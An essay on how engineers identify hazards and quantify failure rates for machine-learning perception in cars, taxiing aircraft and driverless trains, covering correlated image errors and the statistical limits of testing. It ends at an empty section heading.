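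*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) describes an STPA of a vehicle that produced 103 scenarios that could lead to hazards. Of these, 55 had causes that might involve triggering conditions in the sense of ISO 21448. The other 48 mostly came from faults in control units or communication networks. A list restricted to broken parts would therefore have contained fewer than half of the scenarios. Even so, the diagram of the loop only shows that the camera's output may be wrong, and someone still has to think of possible causes, such as the sun.

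### Describing the conditions

Another approach is to list the conditions in which a component is meant to work, known as its operational design domain. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive this domain from hazards, using the example of a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. They first draw a graph of the car's abilities and what each depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the road layout, the weather, the angle of the sun and the lighting. They then build a fault tree of the events that lead to a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object. Finally, they attach measurable conditions to the events at the bottom of the tree. Fog, for example, has five bands, the thickest being visibility below 60 metres.

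Engineers can test against such bands, and the car can compare them with its sensor readings. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also adjust the boundaries automatically by fitting a decision tree to the results of simulated drives. Some of the resulting rules are implausible. If the fog figure means visibility in metres, as it does in their list of conditions, one pair of rules allows a car to drive at more than 57 kilometres per hour in heavy rain when visibility is under 2.6 kilometres, but not when visibility is better. The decision tree has probably fitted a quirk of the simulations, so engineers would need to review such boundaries before trusting them.

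A more basic difficulty is that a domain description covers only the properties somebody chose to measure, and it is easy to leave out one that matters. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, recalls that his team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained in rain or around roadworks, where people wear such clothes. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do include rain in their list, in centimetres per hour, but a test with simulated rain and pedestrians in ordinary jackets would have missed the problem, because it came from the clothing.

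Some dangerous situations are combinations of ordinary things. Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on, but if the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any reasonable training set includes people, poles and stop signs, and a domain description could list all three without anyone noticing that the combination matters. The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of conditions, and twenty yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million combinations.

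### A method for driverless trains

Since every method leaves gaps, one response is to use several in sequence. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, propose this for railways under the name SACRED, short for "Safe Autonomy of Complex Railway Environments within a Digital space". Their motivating example is a proposed light-rail system in Berlin at the highest grade of automation, with front-mounted cameras to look for obstacles. They worry that average performance can hide a class of rare situations in which a model does badly every time. The method has seven steps:

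1. **Concept assurance:** turn the idea into a description of the railway and its operating conditions, and pick out a crucial part of the operation to study.
2. **Hazard identification:** search that description and the records of earlier systems for hazards. Label each one "physical" or "digital", and rank its components in the manner of HAZOP and SHARD.
3. **Requirements capture:** check the hazards with people who run the railway today, for example by interviewing drivers or reading incident reports, and work out the best response to each.
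4. **Hazard classification:** reassess how critical each hazard is. If step 3 has revealed new sources of danger, update the description and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. **Failure management:** plan what happens when the system misses a serious hazard or responds wrongly, and how to record and analyse such incidents.
6. **Design assurance:** compare the imagined system with technology that exists.
7. **Safe operating concept:** write down the limits within which the train may run, and revise them as knowledge improves.

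A physical hazard has an effect in the real world, while a digital hazard concerns how a computer represents that world. A tree across the line would be a physical hazard, and the computer failing to register the tree would be a digital one. The distinction is useful because analysts have to consider each object both as a thing on the line and as something the camera has to recognise. The loop in step 4 is also sensible, because it lets analysts revise their first list.

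Nobody can judge how complete the resulting lists are. The Berlin system was hypothetical, and Hunter and colleagues leave a full account of the physical and digital split to later work and do not take any Berlin hazard through all seven steps. Relying on drivers also leaves a predictable gap. Drivers know about trespassers, fallen branches and wet leaves, but they have no experience of mistakes that only a camera would make, so they could not have warned Daedalean about the traffic cones.

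### The system that reads no-entry signs

Pai's system for taxiing aircraft shows how an error can get into a careful list. A forward-facing camera sends video to software that prepares the images, and a neural network looks for a no-entry sign in each one. Once further software has confirmed a sign, a braking controller alerts the cockpit through the flight warning system. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

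At the aircraft's maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the system has about 1.2 seconds to recognise a sign. It need not detect signs more than 85 metres away. Pilots get three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking at six metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres for recognising the sign.

The system guards against two kinds of accident. An aircraft may enter a prohibited area, such as a taxiway meant for traffic in the opposite direction, or it may leave the taxiways and roll onto a road.

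Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) carried out the original analysis in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. By Pai's account, their two failure conditions were loss of the alert without the crew's knowledge and malfunction of the alert. The only malfunction they identified was an alert when none was needed. If the aircraft approached a sign and no alert came, they treated that as equivalent to loss.

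Pai divides malfunction into two mutually exclusive states, an inadvertent alert and a missing alert. He distinguishes a missing alert from loss of the function, although the pilot hears nothing in either case. Loss means that the function is unavailable, perhaps because the controller has crashed. An alert can also be missing while the braking system and the flight warning system are both operating and available, because the network fails to recognise the sign.

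In his revised fault tree, the alert can malfunction because the cockpit indication or the braking controller malfunctions, or because of some other random hardware failure. The controller can malfunction because the learned component gives it bad information, either by confirming a sign that isn't there or by failing to confirm one that is.

The correction does not change the figures in this case, because both failure conditions are minor and Pai keeps the earlier probability budgets for comparison. It would matter a great deal in a system that also had a self-test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alerting function is lost on one flight in 10,000 and the network misses a sign on two flights in 10,000. The self-test catches 99% of losses and warns the crew, but it catches none of the missed signs, because the network is still running normally when it misses one. An analyst who classified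 both failures as losses would apply the 99% to the total of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and get 3 × 10⁻⁶ unannounced failures per flight. The correct figure is 10⁻⁶ + 2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 67 times as many.

Even the corrected tree leaves out many events, some of them openly. Pai assumes that the camera works, is firmly mounted and captures the scene faithfully. He also assumes that nothing in view resembles a no-entry sign, that no data get corrupted on the way, and that preparing the images adds nothing misleading. These assumptions exclude events such as a dirty lens or a red-and-white advertisement on a van. He sets false alarms aside too, which he concedes makes his requirements too optimistic. The tree also leaves out automatic braking, so it doesn't cover an aircraft braking hard for a sign that isn't there, which could throw a standing flight attendant to the floor.

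Pai would handle unusual inputs by including them in the operational design domain. In his view, a model's failure on abnormal images mostly shows that someone described the domain badly, much as aviation engineers treat fragile software as a problem with its requirements. This assigns responsibility sensibly, but it makes the failure probability only as reliable as the description. If nobody described an input, the test images will lack it, and the measured error rate will not reflect failures on it.

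### How likely is something new?

Kaplan and Garrick add a catch-all scenario, "other", which makes any list complete by definition. Critics who think the analysts have forgotten something must then argue about how much probability "other" deserves. This is a better argument because evidence can bear on it. For example, if a plant has run for years without a surprise, that is a reason to keep that probability low.

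With a log of past events, statisticians can go further. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. Count the events in the log, n, and the types that appear in it exactly once, n₁. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next event will be of a type not yet in the log is

P(new type) ≈ n₁ / n.

Suppose a railway has logged 5,000 events in front of its trains, and 25 of them are of types that appear only once, such as a sofa or a hot-air balloon. The estimated share of future events that will be of new types is then 25 / 5,000, or about 0.5%.

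To see why this works, suppose one event is chosen at random and removed from the log. It would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 4,999 if it was the only one of its type. That is true of 25 of the 5,000 events, so the chance of a surprise is 0.5%. The next event should be about as likely to surprise someone who has seen all 5,000.

The estimate is rough, since another log of the same length might easily contain 18 one-off types or 32. It also assumes that events are independent and that the future resembles the past, and it depends on how finely the railway sorts events into types. New types will be much rarer if every sofa, balloon and shopping trolley counts as "object on track" than if each colour of sofa is a separate type.

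The log may also have gaps. If the trains record only what their obstacle detector picks up, an object it cannot detect never enters the log. Reichenbächer and colleagues want to collect driving scenarios from ordinary customers' cars, which would provide far more data than a few test vehicles. Their software searches the recordings for predefined patterns, such as a car that cuts in and then brakes. This works well for counting known scenarios but could miss events that fit none of the patterns.

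### How long would it take to see everything?

Another calculation treats scenarios as collectible cards. The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many packets, each holding one card, a child must buy to complete a set. With 100 equally common cards, the first packet always contains a new card, but the last missing card takes 100 packets on average. The expected total is 100/100 + 100/99 + … + 100/1, or about 519 packets.

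Some types of driving scenario are much rarer than others, and the rarest largely determine how many scenarios engineers must sample to see every type. If one type makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, engineers need 10,000 on average to see it once, and about 30,000 to be 95% sure of seeing it. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes how to estimate the required number by simulation when frequencies are unequal. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, records how many draws that took, and repeats this many times. Engineers then choose a number of samples that was enough in, say, 95% of the runs.

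They can use this to decide when to stop collecting, but only if they already know how many types there are and roughly how common each one is. The calculation can show that a test drive was probably long enough to include every scenario on the list, but not that the list is complete.

Koopman (2018) showed how much depends on the number of types. Imagine a self-driving car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and a manufacturer that tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds. The testers will meet about 1,000 surprises in either of two cases:

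| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| What a billion miles of testing reveals | Each type about ten times | About 1% of the types |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

In the second case, a billion miles of testing and a thousand successful repairs improve the car by 1%. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, a distribution of rare events that hardly matter individually but do matter together. He argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that it could prevent any developer from succeeding by simply driving, waiting for failures and fixing them.

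The Good-Turing estimate differs sharply between these two cases. With 100 types, practically none would appear only once among the 1,000 surprises, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 would appear only once, and the estimate would be 99%. A manufacturer can therefore find out which case applies by checking whether the surprises in its log have started to repeat, although it has to encounter a fair number of dangerous surprises first.

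The heaviness of the tail probably depends on the setting. Delseny and colleagues suggest that most unknown events are only theoretical, given what people already know about the world, and note that aviation limits its assessments to "foreseeable conditions". Their suggestion is plausible for a metro in a sealed tunnel with platform-edge doors, but much less so for city streets. Koopman now thinks city streets present, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, meaning anything under-represented in the training data. He also notes that retraining on a problem does not always fix it. A taxiway or an open railway line falls between these two settings, and its surroundings keep changing.

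For this reason, ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep the list open after they start selling the car. Before release, they have to set up a process for monitoring the car in use, and they may have to reconsider the risk when new hazards or triggering conditions appear.

### The harm in what nobody has seen

All these calculations estimate how often new types of event occur, but not how harmful they are. Suppose the railway with 5,000 logged events records two events per operating hour. If each has a 0.5% chance of being a new type, a new type appears about every 100 hours. To keep collisions with obstacles within a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, fewer than one in a million of these new events can lead to a collision. That fraction depends on what the events are and how the train responds to them, neither of which affects the 0.5% estimate.

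Engineers can improve on this slightly by grading the one-off events by severity. If one of the 25 nearly killed somebody, they can estimate by the same reasoning that about 1 in 5,000 future events will be both new and that dangerous. If none of them did, the estimate is zero, which is not credible.

Very severe events are also the ones most likely to be missing from the log. Koopman compares them to lottery jackpots. The odds of winning the top prize in the American Powerball lottery are about 1 in 292 million, so a researcher who recorded the results of a million tickets would have only a 0.3% chance of seeing it. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability of prizes not yet seen might be tiny and accurate. Yet a jackpot of 292 million dollars adds about a dollar to the average value of every ticket, and records without a jackpot win would not show this.

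## How does an error rate per image become a failure rate per hour?

To convert an error rate per image into a failure rate per hour, engineers need to know how often the component has to be right and how many images it must get wrong before it fails. The arithmetic is easy, but the usual formulas assume that successive images are independent, which is rarely true.

### Demands per hour

A demand is one occasion on which the component must give a correct output. Delseny and colleagues convert with a single multiplication:

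failures per hour = failures per demand × demands per hour.

Their example is a detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, where they assume it has to recognise one obstacle a minute, it fails 60 × 10⁻³ = 6 × 10⁻² times per hour, or about once in 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same detector fails 10⁻³ times per hour, or about once in six weeks of continuous driving.

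These demand rates are round numbers for illustration. A safety case needs real ones, which matter as much as the quality of the model. A vehicle that spends a tenth of its time in the city and the rest in the countryside would average 6.9 × 10⁻³ failures per hour, with 87% of them in the city. To achieve 10⁻⁷ failures per hour in the city, the detector could miss at most one obstacle in 600 million.

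Multiplying an overall miss rate by an overall demand rate also underestimates the failure rate if the detector does worst where obstacles are most common. Engineers can avoid this by calculating the failure rate in each setting and averaging the results, weighted by the time spent in each.

False alarms need a different count, because they can happen on any image of an empty road or track. A camera that takes ten images per second takes 36,000 per hour. If the model detects a nonexistent obstacle in one image in a thousand, it does so 36 times an hour, however few real obstacles there are.

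### How many wrong images make a failure?

Delseny and colleagues treat each obstacle as one image to recognise. In practice, a camera records the same obstacle many times as the vehicle approaches, and misclassifying a single image may do no harm.

Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, gives formulas for three possibilities. This master's thesis, written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, deals with models that output a number, such as a predicted change in a helicopter's path as it lines up with a runway. An output counts as an error if it is further from the truth than a chosen safety threshold. Let p be the share of outputs that are errors and N the number of outputs per hour. The last column assumes p = 10⁻³ and ten outputs per second:

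| What causes a failure | Probability of failure in an hour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any single error | 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ | Practically 1 |
| k errors in a row | (N/k) × pᵏ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for k = 3 |
| At least m errors within a window of n outputs | About N × P(at least m errors in n) | 8 × 10⁻³ for 3 errors in 12 |

The same model could therefore be certain to fail within the hour, or have about a 1 in 80,000 chance of failing, depending on how the rest of the system handles its errors.

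The formulas are approximate. The formula for errors in a row divides the hour into separate blocks of three outputs, but a run of three errors can begin at any output, so the true figure is nearly three times as high. The window formula overestimates because one cluster of errors can fall in several overlapping windows and is counted in each. A more serious problem is that all three formulas assume errors are independent. Dalla Corte calls this a strong assumption and, partly for that reason, leaves the formulas out of the thesis's main method.

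### Requirements for the sign detector

Pai uses a window to derive requirements for the system that warns pilots of a no-entry sign. The derivation starts from the fault tree's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ misses per sign. With two signs on a four-hour flight, this gives 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight hour, a tenth of the 10⁻³ allowed for the whole failure condition, which also has other causes.

The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

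Pai treats each image as an independent trial with the same miss probability p. The chance of missing seven particular images and detecting the other five is p⁷ × (1 − p)⁵. Since there are 792 ways to choose seven images out of 12, the chance of exactly seven misses is 792 × p⁷ × (1 − p)⁵. Adding the corresponding terms for eight to 12 misses gives the binomial formula:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

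where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.

With p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective. With p = 0.124, the total is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, equal to the objective. Pai therefore requires the network to miss at most 10% of the images that show a sign, and treats 12.4% as the point at which the component stops being good enough.

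The result is very sensitive to the miss rate p, because missing a sign requires at least seven wrong images. Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a missed sign 78 times as likely.

The tolerable miss rate per image also depends on how many detections are needed for confirmation. If seven were needed instead of six, the network could miss only about 8% of images and still meet the objective. If five were enough, it could miss about 17%. If one were enough, it could miss 49%, but a single false detection would then cause a false alarm. If the network falsely detected a sign in 1% of empty images, and those errors were independent, 11% of 12-image windows without a sign would raise a false alarm, compared with fewer than one in a billion when six detections are needed. Pai's requirements account for missed signs but not for false alarms.

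Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial. They allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required five detections to confirm a sign. Under the binomial formula, that combination would miss about four signs in 10,000, which is twice Pai's objective.

Pai adds a limit on the share of misses within a window. He takes the expected number of misses, 1.2, adds one standard deviation, 1.04, and divides by 12 to get 0.187. This makes more sense as a warning value that engineers track across many signs than as a limit for a single window. Three misses out of 12 would exceed it, and a network with p = 0.1 and independent errors would have three or more misses at one sign in nine.

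### When images fail together

The 12 images span about 1.2 seconds, so the aircraft moves only about a metre and a half between images. The sun, the rain, the dirt on the sign and the scratch on the lens hardly change in that time, so misses tend to occur in consecutive images.

In the extreme case, the network misses either all 12 images of a sign or none of them. It still misses 10% of images, but it now also misses 10% of signs, which is 2,000 times the figure for independent errors and 500 times the objective.

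Partly correlated errors can also push the failure rate far above the objective. In an invented example, the light is poor on a fifth of approaches, and the network misses 30% of images in poor light and 5% in good light. The average is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the network meets the requirement. If errors within each approach are independent once the light is known, the binomial formula gives a 3.9% chance of missing the sign in poor light and a negligible chance in good light. Overall, the component misses 0.2 × 0.039 ≈ 0.0077 of the signs, or 39 times the objective. Yet the correlation between errors on any two images of the same sign is only about 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always agree.

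Much less than that is enough to break the objective. Suppose that errors are independent on most approaches, but on a few the component errs on either all 12 images or none, and the miss rate is 0.1 on both kinds of approach. If the second kind makes up one approach in 670, the component already reaches the limit its objective allows.

| How the errors occur (10% of images missed in every case) | Signs missed | Compared with the objective |
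|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| All 12 together on one approach in 670 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Equal |
| More often in poor light | 7.7 × 10⁻³ | 39 times |
| All 12 together on every approach | 0.1 | 500 times |

The worst case is worse than the last row. A network could miss exactly seven images at 17% of signs and none at the others. Its error rate per image would still be 10%, but it would fail to confirm 17% of signs. No pattern can do worse at that error rate, because every missed sign requires at least seven missed images. The share of missed signs is therefore never more than 12p/7, whatever the correlation. To be sure of meeting the objective from the per-image figure alone, engineers would have to limit p to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or one image in 8,600, whereas Pai can allow one in ten by assuming that errors are independent.

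A faster camera helps much less when images tend to fail together than when they fail independently. If the camera took 24 images in the same 1.2 seconds and the system required 12 detections, a missed sign would be nearly 600 times less likely under the binomial formula, which assumes independence. In the example with poor light, the improvement would be little more than threefold, because the extra images would come from the same bad approaches. If all the images failed together, there would be no improvement.

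### Pai's defence of the requirements

Pai addresses correlation by using the binomial model only to set the requirements. Engineers must then test the component on realistic, correlated images against each requirement, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on missed signs.

This reply works for the limit on missed signs. If engineers record whole approaches and count the signs the component fails to confirm, the result will include the effect of correlation, whatever its cause. In the example with poor light, they would count about 77 missed signs in 10,000 approaches, where the objective allows two. But each approach counts as one trial, however many images it contains, so engineers need far more recordings than a test of single images would suggest.

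Even with this reply, the limit on missed images guarantees the objective only if the errors are independent. Pai says that the requirements meet the objective "by construction". He argues that random errors lie between the ideal of a network that is always right and the worst case of one that is always wrong, so requirements based on random errors are the minimum tolerable. But a network that fails mainly in poor light also lies between those extremes, and it can meet the 10% limit exactly while missing 39 times as many signs as the objective allows.

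A network can also exceed the 10% limit and be safe in this respect. Suppose it misses the first five images of every sign, because the sign is still too small, and detects the sign in the remaining seven. It misses 42% of images but confirms every sign.

The per-image figure therefore works best as a target for the people who train the network, who need something they can measure every day. It cannot replace a test on whole approaches. Engineers who want a per-image limit that gives more protection could apply it separately in each condition that affects many images at once. A network that misses at most 10% of images in poor light, and at most 10% in good light, would meet the objective if light were the only thing the images had in common. But it is hard to find all the other conditions that images can share, such as a faded sign or an unusual background.

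Dalla Corte also lists the dependence between consecutive errors as an uncertainty of the runway-alignment system, and prescribes a correlation analysis to address it.

### What railways need and what models achieve

Railway engineers face larger gaps, because a missed obstacle or a misread signal can kill. In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) worked through one example from the railways and one from the car industry, and found that machine learning performed far below what the safety objectives required. They questioned remedies including temporal redundancy, the repetition of a judgement over time, which Pai's 12 images provide.

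Their finding dates from June 2022, and models have improved since, but a rough calculation for signals indicates the size of the remaining gap. Suppose a passenger train meets three stop signals an hour, and no other system would halt it if its vision component misread one. To meet the European target of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour for accidents with multiple deaths, the component could misread at most one stop signal in three billion. The National Academies reported in 2025 that the best computer vision algorithm classified 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects. Its error rate of 3% is about 100 million times too high. The comparison is harsh, because telling a red signal from a green one is easier than sorting photographs of all kinds of objects, and a train's camera sees each signal more than once. The repeated views help less if their errors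 are strongly correlated.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, carry out the whole conversion for obstacle detection on trains that have no staff on board and travel at up to 120 kilometres per hour. They set the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour because they reason that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. They assume that the detector encounters an obstacle, or images too poor to use, twice in 24 hours. A single detector could then miss about one obstacle in 800,000 and still meet the tolerable rate.

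From published reports, they conclude that no image classifier of the time, learned or conventional, had an error rate below 0.02, and they calculate with 0.04. One such detector would fail 3.3 × 10⁻³ times per hour, about 33,000 times the limit. They therefore pair a neural network with conventional image-processing software and have the train react if either reports an obstacle. If the two fail independently, the pair misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of obstacles. At two demands a day, that makes 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, still more than a thousand times too many. (Gleirscher and colleagues print 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from their own inputs.) Three such pairs, again assumed independent, bring the rate down to

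(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is well within the limit.

Gleirscher and colleagues handle repeated images more cautiously than Pai. They apply the classifier's error rate once per obstacle, as though all images of an obstacle succeeded or failed together, so a second image doesn't reduce the chance of error. They are optimistic instead in assuming that the six detectors fail independently.

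The demand rate can also change their conclusion. At one obstacle a minute, the rate Delseny and colleagues assume for a city, the same six detectors would fail 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which exceeds the limit. Few freight trains would meet that many obstacles, but anyone claiming that the system is safe enough has to specify the kind of line it runs on.

More recent railway work disagrees about what the objective should be. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that earlier analyses assigned selected driving functions safety integrity levels starting at 1 and reaching 3 in exceptional cases. safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless trains, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. A detector with an error rate of 0.04 misses that objective by a factor of four, compared with a factor of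 33,000 for the objective Gleirscher and colleagues use.

Part of this difference may come from what counts as a demand. A detector that faces two demands a day and fails on 1% of them fails about 8 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. With the same 1% failure rate, matching a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would require demands to occur only once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. That is implausibly rare if every object on the track is a demand, but less so if the term covers only situations in which somebody will die unless the detector works. An objective stated per demand means little until engineers have defined the demand and estimated how often it occurs.

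The objective could instead be a detector as good as a human driver, but the figures for drivers also conflict. Thomas and Conrad describe an assumed human error rate of 10⁻³ per hour as simplistic, and cite recent research which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. At two obstacles a day, the assumed rate would mean that drivers fail on about 1.2% of them. A detector that misses 4% of obstacles looks worse than a driver on the hourly figure and much better on the collision figure. The collision figure overstates the detector's advantage, however, because in some of the collisions that drivers cannot avoid, the train has no room left to stop even if the obstacle is recognised.

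## How much evidence shows that a failure rate is low enough?

Once engineers have set a limit on the failure rate and decided what counts as a demand, they have to show that the component stays within the limit. The best result a test can give is no failures. That can be enough for a modest limit, but nobody can run a test long enough to demonstrate the rates aviation sets for catastrophic failures.

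### Tests without a failure

If a component fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others, it gets through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers want n to be so large that a component this bad, or worse, would rarely get through. For 95% confidence, "rarely" means at most one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 3/p, approximately.

The 3 in 3/p is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. If one failure occurs during the test, the amount of testing needed for 95% confidence rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

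Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, so it would have to recognise about 15,000 in a row to show that it meets this limit. The same rule applies to failure rates per hour. A function limited to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would have to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to accumulate those hours.

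A component also has to be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing. If its real failure rate is half the limit, it passes 22% of the time, and if it is a tenth of the limit, 74%. A sign detector that misses 10% of images, with independent errors, misses only a quarter as many signs as Pai allows, but it would still fail the 15,000-sign test more than half the time. If the model is retrained, the test has to start again from zero.

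### Why more testing does not reach 10⁻⁹

Engineers knew about this problem long before anyone proposed certifying neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to occur.

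They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers find and repair bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For five other programs, the corresponding time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Using several independently written versions of a program didn't solve the problem either, because proving that the versions fail independently takes just as much testing.

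Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they receive inputs in use. A system that receives one input a day, for example, would need only 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second. Flight controls receive inputs far too often to qualify. The freight-train obstacle detector of Gleirscher and colleagues meets only two obstacles a day and is allowed to miss about one in 800,000. A failure-free test would need 2.5 million obstacles. A computer could replay recordings of them in a month at one per second, but one train would need 3,400 years to collect those recordings.

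Littlewood and Strigini, the two reliability researchers who later defended probabilistic evaluation against Daniels and Tudor, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it survives another t hours is

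t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Showing that its median time to failure is a billion hours requires first observing it run for a billion hours without failing.

Prior knowledge can shorten the test. In the simplest version of their model, it works like b extra failure-free hours, and the formula becomes (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). But to claim a median of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, an engineer needs prior knowledge equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the confidence.

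A developer's track record is only limited evidence that its next product will be reliable enough. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n past attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will do so again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next product falls short, and few developers could prove that all ten earlier products were reliable enough.

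Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand, on how low a failure rate anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They say faster computers have moved it by making very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt in such tests is whether the test equipment checks the answers correctly. For a learned component, that check usually depends on human-written labels. Engineers can recheck every apparent failure, but they will not notice an image that the annotator and the model both got wrong in the same way.

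Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults. Others argue that because nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, aviation is right to certify software without trying to. Littlewood and Strigini answer that people ought to know before they board when a probabilistic argument gives only weak grounds for confidence in a system. Their answer seems right for learned components too.

### Bounds from learning theory

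Machine-learning researchers have their own way of calculating how many examples a test needs. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average over a sample lies far from the true average. For a model with a fixed but unknown error rate, the number of independent samples must be at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the tolerance and δ is the chance that the measured rate is off by more than ε.

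Pai's limit on missed images for the sign detector is 10%, and the breaking point is 12.4%. He sets the tolerance ε to half the gap, 0.012, and δ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 images.

Pai calls this figure pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution of errors, including the least favourable one. He suggests approximating the binomial distribution with a normal curve instead, which would reduce the figure to about 6,800 for a miss rate near 10%.

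The samples must also be independent, so it is safest to take one image from each approach, which requires 26,393 approaches. Testing whole approaches requires only 15,000 if none fails, but gives less confidence. At Pai's significance level of one in a thousand, that test would require about 35,000 approaches, but correlation between images would not distort the result.

Hoeffding's inequality is also badly suited to rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, it requires 37 million samples, even if none of them produces a miss. The 3/p rule requires 15,000. Hoeffding's figure is so much larger because it grows with the square of 1/ε. The inequality allows for the wide scatter in results that a failure rate near one half would produce, but results scatter much less when failures are rare.

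Delseny and colleagues present a different kind of bound, with a far larger result. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and a model of complexity 10⁵, it calls for about 10¹⁵ samples. Here complexity measures how many different patterns of answers the family of functions can produce, and the number of samples grows roughly as

complexity / ε² = 10⁵ / (10⁻⁵)² = 10¹⁵.

Part of the gap between this and Pai's figure comes from the tolerance, which is 1,200 times finer. The rest arises because Delseny and colleagues want to infer the model's true error from its error on the training images. With enough functions to choose from, some will do well on those images by luck, so the bound must hold for every function at once. For M functions, this replaces ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's formula with ln(2M/δ). The logarithm of M is very large for a large neural network, and the complexity measure serves the same purpose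 when there are too many functions to count.

With a separate test set, the model's size no longer matters, because the model is fixed before testing and so M = 1. At Delseny and colleagues' tolerance and Pai's δ, the test set would need 38 billion images, which is far fewer than a million billion but still infeasible.

The advantage lasts only while the test set stays separate. If engineers try 100 finished models on it and keep the best, M is 100 and Pai's figure rises to about 42,000, which is tolerable. If they study the errors and retrain the model to fix them, the test images become training images and the simple formula no longer applies. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) therefore proposes that a certification team hold the test images and tell developers only the general nature of the failures.

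Their own test set also shows how little independent evidence a large number of images can provide. Its 3,488 real runway images come from nine flights. If all the images were independent and the model got every one right, engineers could claim a failure rate below about 9 × 10⁻⁴ per image. If each flight counted as a single trial, they could claim only that the model fails on fewer than 28% of flights.

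### Using what engineers already believe

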